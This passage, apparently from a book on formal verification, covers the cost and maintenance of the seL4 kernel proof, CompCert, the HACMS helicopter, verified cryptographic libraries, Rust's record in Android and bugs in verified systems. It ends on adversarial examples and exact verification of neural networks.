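The team designed seL4 and its proof together, and made many design decisions for the sake of the proof. They could not have proved an existing kernel correct at this cost.

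Kernel designers usually work up from the hardware, while proof specialists work down from a simple model. The Haskell prototype suited both groups because the designers could run real programs on it in a simulator and the proof team could import it into Isabelle. Haskell also forces programmers to show when a function changes shared data. New kernel programmers who worked directly in C repeatedly broke invariants by accident.

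Most calls to the kernel have two phases. The kernel first checks the request without changing anything, then carries it out in a phase that cannot fail. It therefore never has to undo a half-finished operation, and the proof does not have to cover that case.

Interrupts were a larger problem. If a device can interrupt the kernel at any moment, the proof has to cover every possible interruption. seL4 runs with interrupts switched off and checks for waiting ones at a few chosen points in its longest operations. When it finds one, it saves its progress, leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation, repeating all its checks. The designers also restricted the kernel to one processor core.

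The team also moved decisions about memory out of the kernel. After starting up, seL4 hands all free memory to the first user program, which controls how it is shared out. The team therefore had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism works, however the memory is shared. A program that creates a new thread has to supply the memory for it, so it cannot use up kernel memory that other programs need.

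The programmers also gave up C's goto statement, function calls through pointers and taking the address of a local variable. The researchers thought the resulting design was better overall and recommended the method even to teams that do not intend to prove anything.

### Later proofs about security and the binary

To narrow the specification gap, the team also proved security properties of the abstract specification between 2009 and 2013. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, dates the proof of integrity to August 2011 and the proof of confidentiality to May 2013. Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities authorise. Refinement preserves this property, so a proof about the abstract specification also holds for the C code. The integrity proof took 7.4 person-months.

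Confidentiality was harder, because refinement does not always preserve it. Suppose a specification permits a program to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. An implementation might always set it to the opposite of a secret bit. Both values are permitted, so the implementation refines the specification, but anyone who reads the variable learns the secret. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a version of the specification that left no visible choices open, and repaired the earlier proofs to match. They also changed the scheduler to rotate between isolated groups of programs on a fixed timetable, because a program could otherwise learn about other groups from when it got to run.

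This work took 40.7 person-months, whereas Klein and colleagues estimated that proving confidentiality directly from the C code would have taken at least 20 person-years. Once a team has completed the first proof, proving further guarantees can take much less effort.

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler correctly translated C into the binary instructions that the processor executes. The team first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed on starting because the instructions for assembling its parts into one file contained assumptions about the old compiler. The team decided to check the ordinary compiler's output instead. By June 2013 automated provers could compare the binary with the C code function by function, but only with some of the compiler's optimisations switched off, which typically made the kernel's operations 15 to 25%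 slower. The check found no genuine compiler errors.

### What the published totals count

Published figures for the seL4 proof range from 11 to 25 person-years, mainly because they count different things. The 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues has the most detailed account.

| Person-years | What the figure includes |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | Designing, documenting, coding and testing the kernel, with no proof |
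| 11 | The two refinement proofs for seL4: about 8 for the first and 3 for the second |
| 12 | An earlier estimate of the work on verifying the kernel itself |
| 20 | The two proofs, the specifications (0.5) and reusable tools and libraries (9) |
| 22.7 | Everything in the 20, more exactly 20.5, and the 2.2 for the kernel |
| 25 | An earlier total for the whole project, including models that the team never used |

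*From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (Klein) gives the figures of 12 and 25. An article later discussed on a mailing list claimed that verification made a system about 25 times as expensive to develop. Toby Murray (2015), who had worked on the proofs, replied that he could see how somebody might reach that conclusion from the 25 person-years, since a simple kernel without a proof takes about one. He recommended using the 2014 figures instead.

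The 2014 paper gives a cost of $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years. Klein had earlier given $700 per line for the 25 person-years and less than $350 for the 12. Since 22.7 and 25 person-years are nearly the same amount of work, the difference between $362 and $700 must come mostly from the assumed price of labour. For 8,700 lines, $362 implies about $140,000 per person-year and $700 implies about $240,000. microkerneldude's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on Heiser's blog, gives the cost as under $400 per line without the tools, but the 2014 figure includes them.

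By 2013, later proofs had taken another eight or nine person-years, bringing the total to about 31. They covered confidentiality, integrity, the binary, a hand-optimised path for messages and a method of setting up systems correctly.

The proof ran to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, more than 20 for each line of C. The team spent 11 person-years verifying 7,500 lines, or about three lines per person per working day. A specialist on the communications program of the early 1980s managed between two and six. The newer tools made it possible to finish a fully machine-checked proof about a real kernel written in ordinary C, though they did not make people faster per line.

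### Comparison with unverified kernels

The best comparison is with Pistachio, an earlier L4 kernel that a university group in Karlsruhe built in about six person-years without claiming a proof of correctness. The seL4 team spent 2.2 person-years on design and code, so the Haskell prototype does not seem to have slowed them down.

Including its proof and tools, seL4 took nearly four times as many person-years as Pistachio. It took a little over twice as many without the nine person-years spent on tools. The comparison may understate the effort Pistachio required, because its six person-years exclude finding and fixing bugs after release. It also involves only one other kernel, and the estimates are rough.

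Klein and colleagues also expected that a team using the same method could build a similar kernel and prove it correct in eight person-years, twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary software of this size. The claim that proof only doubles the cost comes from this forecast, which was about a project that nobody had carried out.

All these figures are well below the $1,000 per line that developers quoted for certified kernels. Klein acknowledged that the comparison was not entirely fair, since certification mostly concerns security and includes much besides verification. The comparison still suggests that the small market of buyers who would otherwise pay for certification could already afford proof.

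### How the cost grows with size

Heiser's 2016 post gives the cost of the seL4 proof as 1.4 person-years per thousand lines, so 10,000 lines would take 14. At a constant rate, 100,000 lines would take 140. The post adds, however, that effort grows roughly with the square of size. For n thousand lines, the estimate then becomes

effort = 14 × (n/10)² person-years.

By this estimate, a proof for 100,000 lines of code would take 1,400 person-years. At $140,000 per person-year, it would cost nearly $200 million, or about $2,000 per line. A proof for a million lines, which is still much smaller than Linux, would take 140,000 person-years.

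Invariants plausibly explain the quadratic growth. If a kernel has ten operations and each adds one invariant, the team has to prove that every operation preserves every invariant, which takes 100 proofs. A kernel with twenty operations would need 400.

The rule rests on less direct measurements. *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) found that the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* gives the sample as 15,018 lemmas, which are intermediate results used to build larger proofs. Other studies of seL4 found that the specification grows in proportion to the code, and that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these findings suggest that effort grows with the square of the code's size.

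Klein, Andronick and colleagues warn in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the three studies measured slightly different things. In most cases, the quadratic relation fitted well only after the researchers left out details of each statement that its proof never used. Other researchers examined about 200 collections of proofs and found that the relation held for only about 50, though proofs about software were among the best fits. The estimate of 1,400 person-years is therefore rough, and it extrapolates to a program ten times larger than the one that supplied most of the data.

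Under the same rule, splitting 100,000 lines into ten independent modules of 10,000 lines would reduce the work to 140 person-years, or 14 per module. Heiser calls such calculations highly optimistic, because the modules need specifications of how they interact. But application programs are usually easier to split into modules than a microkernel is, so they might take less work per line to verify than seL4 did.

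### Why most software stayed out of reach

Klein concluded that the method was unsuitable for casual software development, and that proving the full behaviour of systems with millions of lines of code was infeasible. A German project, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets several operating systems share one machine, but gave up and verified a small model system instead.

Even a company that could afford a proof would have had trouble planning one. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* points out that almost nobody had collected the data needed to estimate a proof's cost or completion date. Existing programs were also hard to verify because their developers had not designed them for proof. The cost of a proof does not depend on how many people use the program. In 2026 Heiser still wrote that an effort like seL4's could be justified only for software that many systems can reuse.

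The researchers responded by leaving most software unverified and limiting the damage it could do. Klein described a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks, such as one for secret and one for top-secret data, and must never let information pass between them. The routing software included a complete copy of Linux, about a million lines, and could access only one network at a time. To switch networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines destroyed that copy, wiped the network cards and started a new one. A proof of security would need to cover the kernel and the manager, but it would hold however Linux behaved. Klein had not yet verified the manager or completed the connection to the kernel's proof, so the device demonstrated the design, but its security had not been proved.

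The Sydney group also tried to reduce the effort that proofs require. It created Cogent, a restricted programming language whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the original program. People then only have to prove that the Cogent program meets its specification. The group wrote two file systems in Cogent and verified two operations of one of them, about 500 lines of code, with 7,500 lines of proof. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, less than half the effort per line for seL4.

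microkerneldude cautioned against reading too much into such small pieces of code, and the caution matters. If effort really grows with the square of size, the cost per line should be many times lower for 500 lines than for 8,700, whatever the language. The file systems also used about twice as much processor time as versions written by hand in C. In 2016 Heiser was confident that verified software would cost no more than ordinary software within a few years. Ten years later, his remark about reusable software shows that the gap had not closed for work done largely by hand.

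### What the proof found and how the kernel performs

By the time the team began proving the C code correct in earnest, student projects and other early use had found 16 bugs. The proof found another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification. In one place, the code compared an interrupt number with zero, although the hardware used 255 to mean no interrupt was waiting. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

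The earlier proof about the design had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, about half of which corrected errors. These errors were more serious, and included missing checks on user input and operations that broke an invariant partway through.

Nobody had tested the C code thoroughly, so the ratio of 144 to 16 does not show how proof compares with thorough testing. The record since 2009 is better evidence. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. In the same period they found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proof did not cover, including the start-up code, the compiler and the hardware, as well as defects in versions of seL4 without a proof, such as the multicore version. The same people wrote the verified and unverified code, so their skill alone cannot explain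 the difference.

To succeed, seL4 had to be fast. In the 1970s the simplifications needed for proof had made the UCLA kernel about ten times slower. Microkernel speed is usually measured by the time taken to pass a message. On one test board, the verified version of seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for OKL4, an unverified kernel with hand-written assembly code. When the team verified the optimised message-passing code, they found a few errors in rare cases. The extra checks needed to fix them raised the time from 224 cycles to 259, but further work brought it down again.

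The proof slows seL4 more clearly in the worst case. Because seL4 mostly ignores interrupts while kernel code runs, an urgent one may have to wait. The first analysis put the longest wait at about a second. Changes to the kernel then cut the guaranteed limit to 481 microseconds, compared with 41 for QNX. The researchers estimated that they could reach about 60 without the requirement for proof, since each additional point where the kernel checks for interrupts needs difficult new invariants.

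### Keeping the proof current

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected in 1979 that real programs change constantly. seL4 has changed throughout its life. After every change, a server rechecks the proofs and shows which parts no longer hold, and somebody then has to repair them.

The effort needed to repair the proof after a change depends less on how much code changes than on how many invariants the change affects. A small optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, but about a week to verify. Adding interrupts and virtual memory to the early version took several person-months to design and build, and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify.

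The most troublesome change affected less than 5% of the code. To speed up replies to messages, the designers introduced capabilities that the kernel creates during a call and deletes after one use. Earlier invariants depended on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under careful restrictions. Repairing the proofs took about one person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

Maintaining the proof has therefore been possible but laborious, and the work discourages some improvements. In 2014, the fastest unverified version of the message code took 188 cycles, and the team had not yet decided whether verifying it was worth the effort. But nobody has had to repair the proof because of a bug fix to verified code, normally one of the most common reasons to change a program. Lewis (2024), in *multikernel roadmap*, put the proof at more than a million lines, five times its size in 2009.

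### What remains unproved in 2026

The proofs assume that the hardware, the start-up code, the assembly code and the management of the processor's caches are correct. The security proofs also assume that people set up the system in certain ways. For instance, devices must not be able to write directly to memory, because a network card with that ability could bypass the kernel.

The confidentiality theorem does not model time, so it does not rule out timing channels, which Sison's group was still working on in June 2026.

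The proofs also apply only to a single core, although nearly all modern processors have several. Lewis explains that known techniques for reasoning about simultaneous activity suit small, self-contained algorithms, but seL4 is comparatively large and not modular. As of 2026, the developers were instead verifying a "multikernel", which runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

The proofs cover some types of processor more fully than others. By 2024 the developers had verified 18 of 32 configurations. seL4's *Development Roadmap* listed correctness and integrity as complete for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones, with confidentiality due by mid-2026. The version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each program can use, which matters for machines that mix critical and less critical tasks, was also not yet fully verified. Heiser expected that work to finish in 2027, but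 the company Proofcraft has already completed this version's correctness proof for RISC-V, an open processor design.

### Where seL4 runs

After trials in drones and a helicopter, seL4 entered national security systems and commercial products. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used it in electric cars since launching the ONVO L60 in 2024. MEP, a communications equipment supplier, has built it into a system for voice contact between aircraft and the ground. Other developers have built satellite and private network systems on it.

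These are specialised uses. Anyone can download the kernel and its proofs for free, and for many years the main obstacle to wider use was the difficulty of building on seL4 rather than its cost. It comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser compares it to an assembly language for operating systems. Most successful products built on it came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several UNSW graduates.

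Several groups now offer more complete systems built on seL4. One such system, UNSW's LionsOS, consists of small modules, most with fewer than 500 lines of code. A second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. LionsOS already runs the seL4 Foundation's website, and its developers expect to finish verifying the system in 2027, partly with automated tools that can handle modules that small.

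## Verified code and memory-safe languages in wide use, 2011 to 2026

Few ordinary programmers have built anything on seL4, but other strong guarantees reached them or their customers, mostly inside tools and libraries that people already used. One of the first came in a compiler.

### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

A compiler bug can introduce errors into a program that has been proved correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria wrote CompCert, the C compiler that the seL4 team tried, and proved that its main stages introduce no such errors.

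Compilers are complicated, but their specification is short: the compiled program must behave as the source program does. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) defines behaviour as what a program reads and writes, and whether it finishes, crashes or runs forever. The compiled program may do only what the source program could have done. This guarantee does not hold if the source program contains an error whose effect C leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. The CompCert compiler therefore offers no protection against the overflow in strcpy.

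The compiler works in 20 passes. For each pass, the team proved that every step of the program before it corresponds to steps with the same inputs and outputs in the program after it, much as in the refinement proof for seL4. These proofs combine into one that covers all 20 passes.

One compiler pass decides which variables can share a register, a storage slot inside the processor. Two variables can share one only if the program never needs both values at the same time. Good assignment methods are hard to prove correct, so the team used an unverified program to assign registers and proved correct only a small checker that looks for conflicting variables. If the checker finds any, compilation stops. A bug in the unverified program can therefore waste time or produce slow code, but not wrong code.

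*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) provided an unusually good test of whether the proof made a difference. The team's tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

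CompCert also had bugs. Six were in its unverified front end, the part that reads C. In one case, a function tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled code returned false. Two more came from the proof's model of the processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on the number in a certain instruction. CompCert produced instructions with numbers outside that limit, such as −44,432, and the next tool in the chain rejected them.

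Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, although it had found bugs in that part of every other compiler tested. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to more of the front end, and about six processor-years of testing found no case where the new version produced wrong code. The tests did not cover floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, because Csmith did not generate them. This is still better evidence that proof prevents bugs than the bug counts for seL4, because the same people used the same tool on verified and unverified compilers.

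By 2018 the proof of CompCert had taken six person-years and ran to 100,000 lines. In early benchmarks, the code CompCert produced was about 12% slower than code from the GCC compiler at its second optimisation level, but more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. Most programmers had no reason to accept even a small loss of speed. Makers of the most critical software often turned optimisation off because they could not trust it, so CompCert could make their code faster.

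Unreliable compilers were also already costing these companies money. MTU makes diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. Kästner and colleagues explain that MTU had to assess each newly discovered bug in its old compiler and sometimes change its own code. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could either pay heavily for further checks or qualify a newer version at its own expense. AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, says on its page *Formally verified compilation* that the compiler went on sale in 2015 and that MTU qualified it for a nuclear project in 2017.

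Aviation took longer. Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated CompCert for Airbus in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, years before the compiler was qualified in early 2026 for a computer on two regional airliners, the ATR 42 and 72. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that developers could for the first time count the use of a compiler towards certification of critical flight software, and so omit some tests of the compiled code. On the project's website, CompCert's developers called the qualification a huge effort. A proof that reduces testing is worth more to buyers in industries like aviation, where regulators require the testing.

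### HACMS and the helicopter

In 2012 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of its test vehicles was the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, professional attackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version in 2013 and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

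The helicopter had a flight computer, which controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and used a camera to navigate. The mission computer's software was one large program running on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved all of it into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This step alone did not make the system safer, but it let them divide the program into parts that could communicate only through a few restricted channels. They then rewrote the parts that handled ground communications, encryption and mission planning in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The camera software stayed on Linux, and the engineers assumed that attackers would take it over. They worked out a similar design on a small quadcopter drone.

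An attacker who controlled the camera could send false data to the mission software, which checked what it received. The attacker could not read the encryption keys or send commands to the flight computer, because seL4 provided no channel for either. This isolation depended on setting up tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities correctly. A tool generated the setup from a description of the parts and their connections, with a proof that the setup matched the description.

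In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from the camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The attackers had all the code and documentation, could see all external communications, and started with full control of the camera's copy of Linux. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

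The proof already covered the kernel, and the attackers were testing what it left out, including the assumptions about the hardware and the way the parts fitted together. Their failure did not prove that these were secure, as Schell would have pointed out. Nobody had verified that the Ivory code did what it should, the networking code was ordinary, unverified C, and the argument that the parts made the whole vehicle secure was informal. The analysis of the quadcopter also excluded radio jamming.

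The project was affordable because it needed little new proof. Others had already funded the proof of seL4, and Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the rebuilding. By the developers' own assessment, such systems could cost less than traditional testing. This applies only where security can be ensured by controlling which parts of the system can communicate. If safety had depended on the camera software recognising obstacles correctly, isolating that software would not have been enough.

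### Cryptographic libraries on billions of devices

Cryptographic code is unusually well suited to proof because it is short, rarely changes, and follows a public standard that specifies what it should compute. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere wrote the HACL* library in F*, a language designed for verification, and compiled it to C. Mozilla added some of this code to its Firefox browser in 2017. The next year, Google's Chrome browser began using code from Fiat-Crypto, a program developed at MIT that generates the arithmetic code for encryption together with a proof that it is correct. Users of both browsers received the verified code without having to do anything, and few can have known they were using it.

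Amazon verified the hand-written assembly code in s2n-bignum, its library for arithmetic on very large numbers, so the proofs don't rely on a compiler being correct. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) describe the library in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*. Its 615 routines had 1,013 proved properties and 860,000 lines of proof, or about 1,400 lines per routine. The fastest routines are the hardest to verify, so the team sometimes verified a slower, simpler version and then proved that the fast one always gives the same result.

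They also proved that some routines do not leak secrets through timing, which the copying function's specification did not cover. A program might compare an attacker's guess with a 16-byte secret one byte at a time and stop at the first difference. The attacker can then try all 256 values for the first byte, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the next. This takes at most 4,096 guesses, instead of up to 2¹²⁸ without timing information. A safe version always compares all 16 bytes. To prove it safe, the team had to consider two runs with different secrets, rather than one run at a time as in an ordinary correctness proof, and show that an observer could not tell them apart.

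In May 2026 Apple published proofs for its implementations of two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The implementations are part of corecrypto, a library on more than 2.5 billion active devices. Apple's engineers translated the official standards into Isabelle by hand, translated their own C code into a simpler modelling language, and used a tool to check that the model matched the code. Another tool translated the model into Isabelle, where the engineers proved in more than 50,000 steps that it agreed with the standards. They then proved that each hand-optimised assembly routine was equivalent to the C routine it replaced.

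Through this work, Apple's engineers found a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA. In rare cases, a number could leave its expected range and make the result wrong without warning, and Apple says its existing tests would not have caught this. The engineers also found and fixed an error in someone else's published proof. Apple's proofs assume that the compiler is correct. One tool could not handle every message length for ML-DSA, so the company relied on testing for part of that code.

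Even if these proofs had cost Apple $25 million, that would have been about one cent per device. Apple also controls the library, the devices and the updates, so it did not have to persuade anyone to switch. TLS, by contrast, kept its unproved padding for years because both ends of a connection had to change together.

### Rust, a weaker guarantee for more programs

All these projects needed specialists to write proofs about particular programs. A memory-safe language instead gives every program written in it the same limited guarantee. Java has done this since 1995, but it relies on a background process that finds and frees unused memory, which makes it unsuitable for much low-level code. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, doesn't need this process because its compiler checks how each program uses memory.

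In Rust every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the value under two rules:

1. At any time, either several borrowers may read the value or a single borrower may change it.
2. No borrower may keep the value for longer than its owner does.

The compiler rejects programs that break these rules. An accepted program cannot use memory it has already freed, and two parts of it running at once cannot change the same data without coordination. Programmers don't write proofs, but they sometimes have to rearrange their code until the compiler accepts it.

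The type checker cannot generally determine whether a position in an array is within bounds, so Rust checks this while the program runs. When given a 512-character message, a Rust version of the faulty copying function would stop before writing the stray byte. An attacker could still crash the service this way but could not use the overflow to take control of it. Rust also does not check that a function copies the right message.

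Some code cannot follow the rules, for instance because it controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers put such code in blocks marked "unsafe", where they may use unchecked pointers but must check the code's soundness themselves. In 2018 Ralf Jung and colleagues published a machine-checked proof, for a simplified version of Rust, that the guarantee holds for a whole program if each library containing unsafe code meets a stated condition. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those libraries.

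Microsoft builds stronger proofs on Rust's memory-safety guarantee. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for ML-KEM and the hash standard SHA-3, in code that test versions of Windows already use. When a Rust function changes an array, no other code can access the array until the function finishes, so a tool can translate the function into one that returns a new array. This removes most of the reasoning about where pointers lead, which is laborious for C. AI agents write many of the proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checks them.

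### The Android figures

Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, provides the best data on Rust in ordinary use. In 2019, developers found 223 memory-safety flaws in Android, 76% of all its vulnerabilities. ThreatDown's *Android's Rusty new code shakes off huge number of memory-safe vulnerabilities* gives 85 flaws for 2022 and a share of 24% by 2024, when the count was below 50, according to The Hacker News (2025). In the latest yearly figures, from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), the share is below 20% for the first time.

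Google left most of Android's old C and C++ code in place and wrote more and more of the new code in Rust, which slightly overtook C++ in net new lines during 2025. This approach can work quickly if the number of flaws in the old code falls over time. Rescorla's pooled data gave a half-life of two and a half years, at which 223 reports a year would fall to about 56 in five years, although that half-life was probably too short. Google introduced other protections over the same period, so the improvement cannot be attributed to Rust alone.

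Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in it, an overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Developers fixed it before any public release, and Android's memory allocator would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. Vander Stoep calculated 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, against about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++.

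One flaw is a small sample, and if the true rate were 1.1 per million lines, there would still be about a 2.5% chance of finding at most one in 5 million lines. But even that rate would be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A bigger problem is that the older code has been under scrutiny for much longer. Flaws in the open-source projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted about four years on average, so some in Android's Rust probably remain undiscovered, though it would take a very large number of them to close the gap.

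About 4% of the Rust code was in unsafe blocks. If that code had as many memory flaws per line as C, 5 million lines of Rust would contain around 200, far more than anyone has found. Vander Stoep suggests that the actual number is lower because many of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks and reviewers look at those blocks more carefully.

Rust also saved Google time. Google's developers needed about 20% fewer revisions for a Rust change than for a C++ change of similar size, and spent about 25% less time on review. They withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the developers wrote both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though teams may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it. Savings this large give a company a reason to adopt Rust even if its customers don't ask for security.

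Android still needs security patches. Google's December 2026 update fixed 85 flaws, two of which could let an attacker run code on a phone without its owner doing anything (The Hacker News, *Google Fixes Android Video Decoder and IMS Flaws That Could Allow RCE*, 2026).

### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep data consistent across several computers even when some of them fail. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the proved part to the network, the disk or other software. Three were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a system that processed the same payment twice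 could still have satisfied it. The other two bugs were in the tools that checked the proofs, and one of them could cause a crash of the automated prover to be mistaken for a successful proof.

They found no errors in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such a system to get right. As with CompCert, the bugs were in the parts that the proofs did not cover.

Murray and van Oorschot describe a similar failure in seL4. In late 2012 the team that proved confidentiality warned that its theorem might not cover information left in parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month, their colleague Anna Lyons found such a leak on the type of processor they had verified. When the kernel switched between programs, it did not clear a small piece of state that records certain memory accesses, so one program could use it to signal to another. The researchers then used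 proof with a more detailed model of the processor to search for other such leaks.

A theorem can also impose conditions that its users cannot accept. The confidentiality proof applies only if seL4 does not pass interrupts from devices to programs, so drivers have to check their devices repeatedly for new events. Murray and van Oorschot note that this would be a severe restriction for many systems. People who ignore the restriction have no proof of confidentiality, although they may believe they do. Even experts can find it hard to tell what a theorem covers. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main correctness theorem well enough to lecture on it.

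Some changes that make a protocol easier to prove secure may not benefit its users. Two cryptographers added a message to WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, so that they could analyse it with standard methods. Murray and van Oorschot could not tell whether the extra message prevented a real attack or only made the proof easier, and anyone who adopts the change has to send that message either way. Their worry is reasonable, but their paper mostly describes what could go wrong and does not measure how often it does.

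### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the four cases on five points that might explain why they spread.

| Case | Property | Core | Reuse | Speed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves like its source | 20 compiler passes | Any program in its subset of C | Slightly slower than optimised GCC code | Makers of critical equipment |
| HACMS helicopter | Only authorised commands reach the flight computer | seL4 and a few small components | Few vehicles, but a shared kernel | Fast enough for normal flight | The US military |
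| Cryptographic libraries | Code computes what a public standard requires | Short routines that rarely change | Up to billions of devices | About as fast as unverified code | Owners of large platforms |
| Rust in Android | No memory errors outside unsafe code | The language's rules and libraries with unsafe code | Any program written in Rust | Close to C and C++ | Google, which also saves development time |

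The table lists only successes, so it cannot show on its own which points were necessary. Two earlier failures, DEC's VAX kernel and Honeywell's SCOMP, help show this. Both had a precise property and a small core, but neither attracted enough customers to cover its cost.

Wide reuse can partly make up for the lack of a determined buyer, and vice versa. The helicopter had few users, but the military wanted the result enough to pay for it. Hardly any phone owner would pay for a proof of ML-KEM, but Apple could spread the cost over billions of devices. Speed matters mainly relative to what the buyer would otherwise use, so CompCert appealed mostly to companies that had switched off optimisation.

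Rust is the exception on size. Android has millions of lines of it, and they change constantly, so a proof like seL4's would be hopeless. Rust's designers instead chose a property, memory safety, that is simple enough for a compiler to check in every program. The effort of guaranteeing it therefore grows roughly in proportion to the amount of code rather than to its square. Programmers who want to know that their code does the right thing still have to test it or prove it correct themselves.

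## Proofs about neural networks, 2013 to 2026

The people who proved seL4 and CompCert correct knew what every line of the code was for, but nobody understands a neural network in this way. Its behaviour depends on weights, often millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. An image classifier, for instance, uses the brightness of a picture's pixels to compute a score for each possible label. Developers can measure how often the right label gets the highest score, which provides average-case assurance, as the thousand random tests did for the copying function.

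### Adversarial examples and failed defences

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) showed that that assurance means little against an attacker. The researchers could change a network's answer more or less as they liked by altering images too slightly for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The same images often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data, so an attacker might not need a copy of the target network.

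Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes each value by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Every change then raises the score, by about 5.9 in total. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.015. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise of this size and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes.

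Researchers published many defences, and attackers broke most of them. The usual attack uses the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to a small change in each pixel. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding random changes or steps that the calculation could not pass through. The adversarial examples still existed, and an attacker could find them by estimating the gradient in another way. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more defences,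 whose designers had already tried to test them against tailored attacks.

The two remaining ICLR defences used adversarial training, an idea from the 2014 paper. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. The better defence still labelled 47% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to about 8 steps out of 255. An undefended network gets 95% right when nobody attacks it and almost none under such an attack. Adversarial training therefore helps, but the 47% was measured only against attacks that people had tried.

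### Exact verification

To rule out untried attacks as well, a proof has to cover every input the attacker could choose. Many verifiers do this for networks made of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the permitted range whose output violates the desired property. If it can show that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

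Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network as an example. It has one input x, two ReLUs and an output y = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). Suppose x is between −1 and 1 and we want to prove that y is never above 1. Each unit is either on, passing its total along, or off, which gives four cases:

1. If only the first unit is on, x is at least 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
2. If only the second unit is on, x is at most 0 and y = x, so y is at most 0.
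3. If both units are on, x must be 0, so y is 0.
4. If both units are off, x must again be 0, so y is 0.

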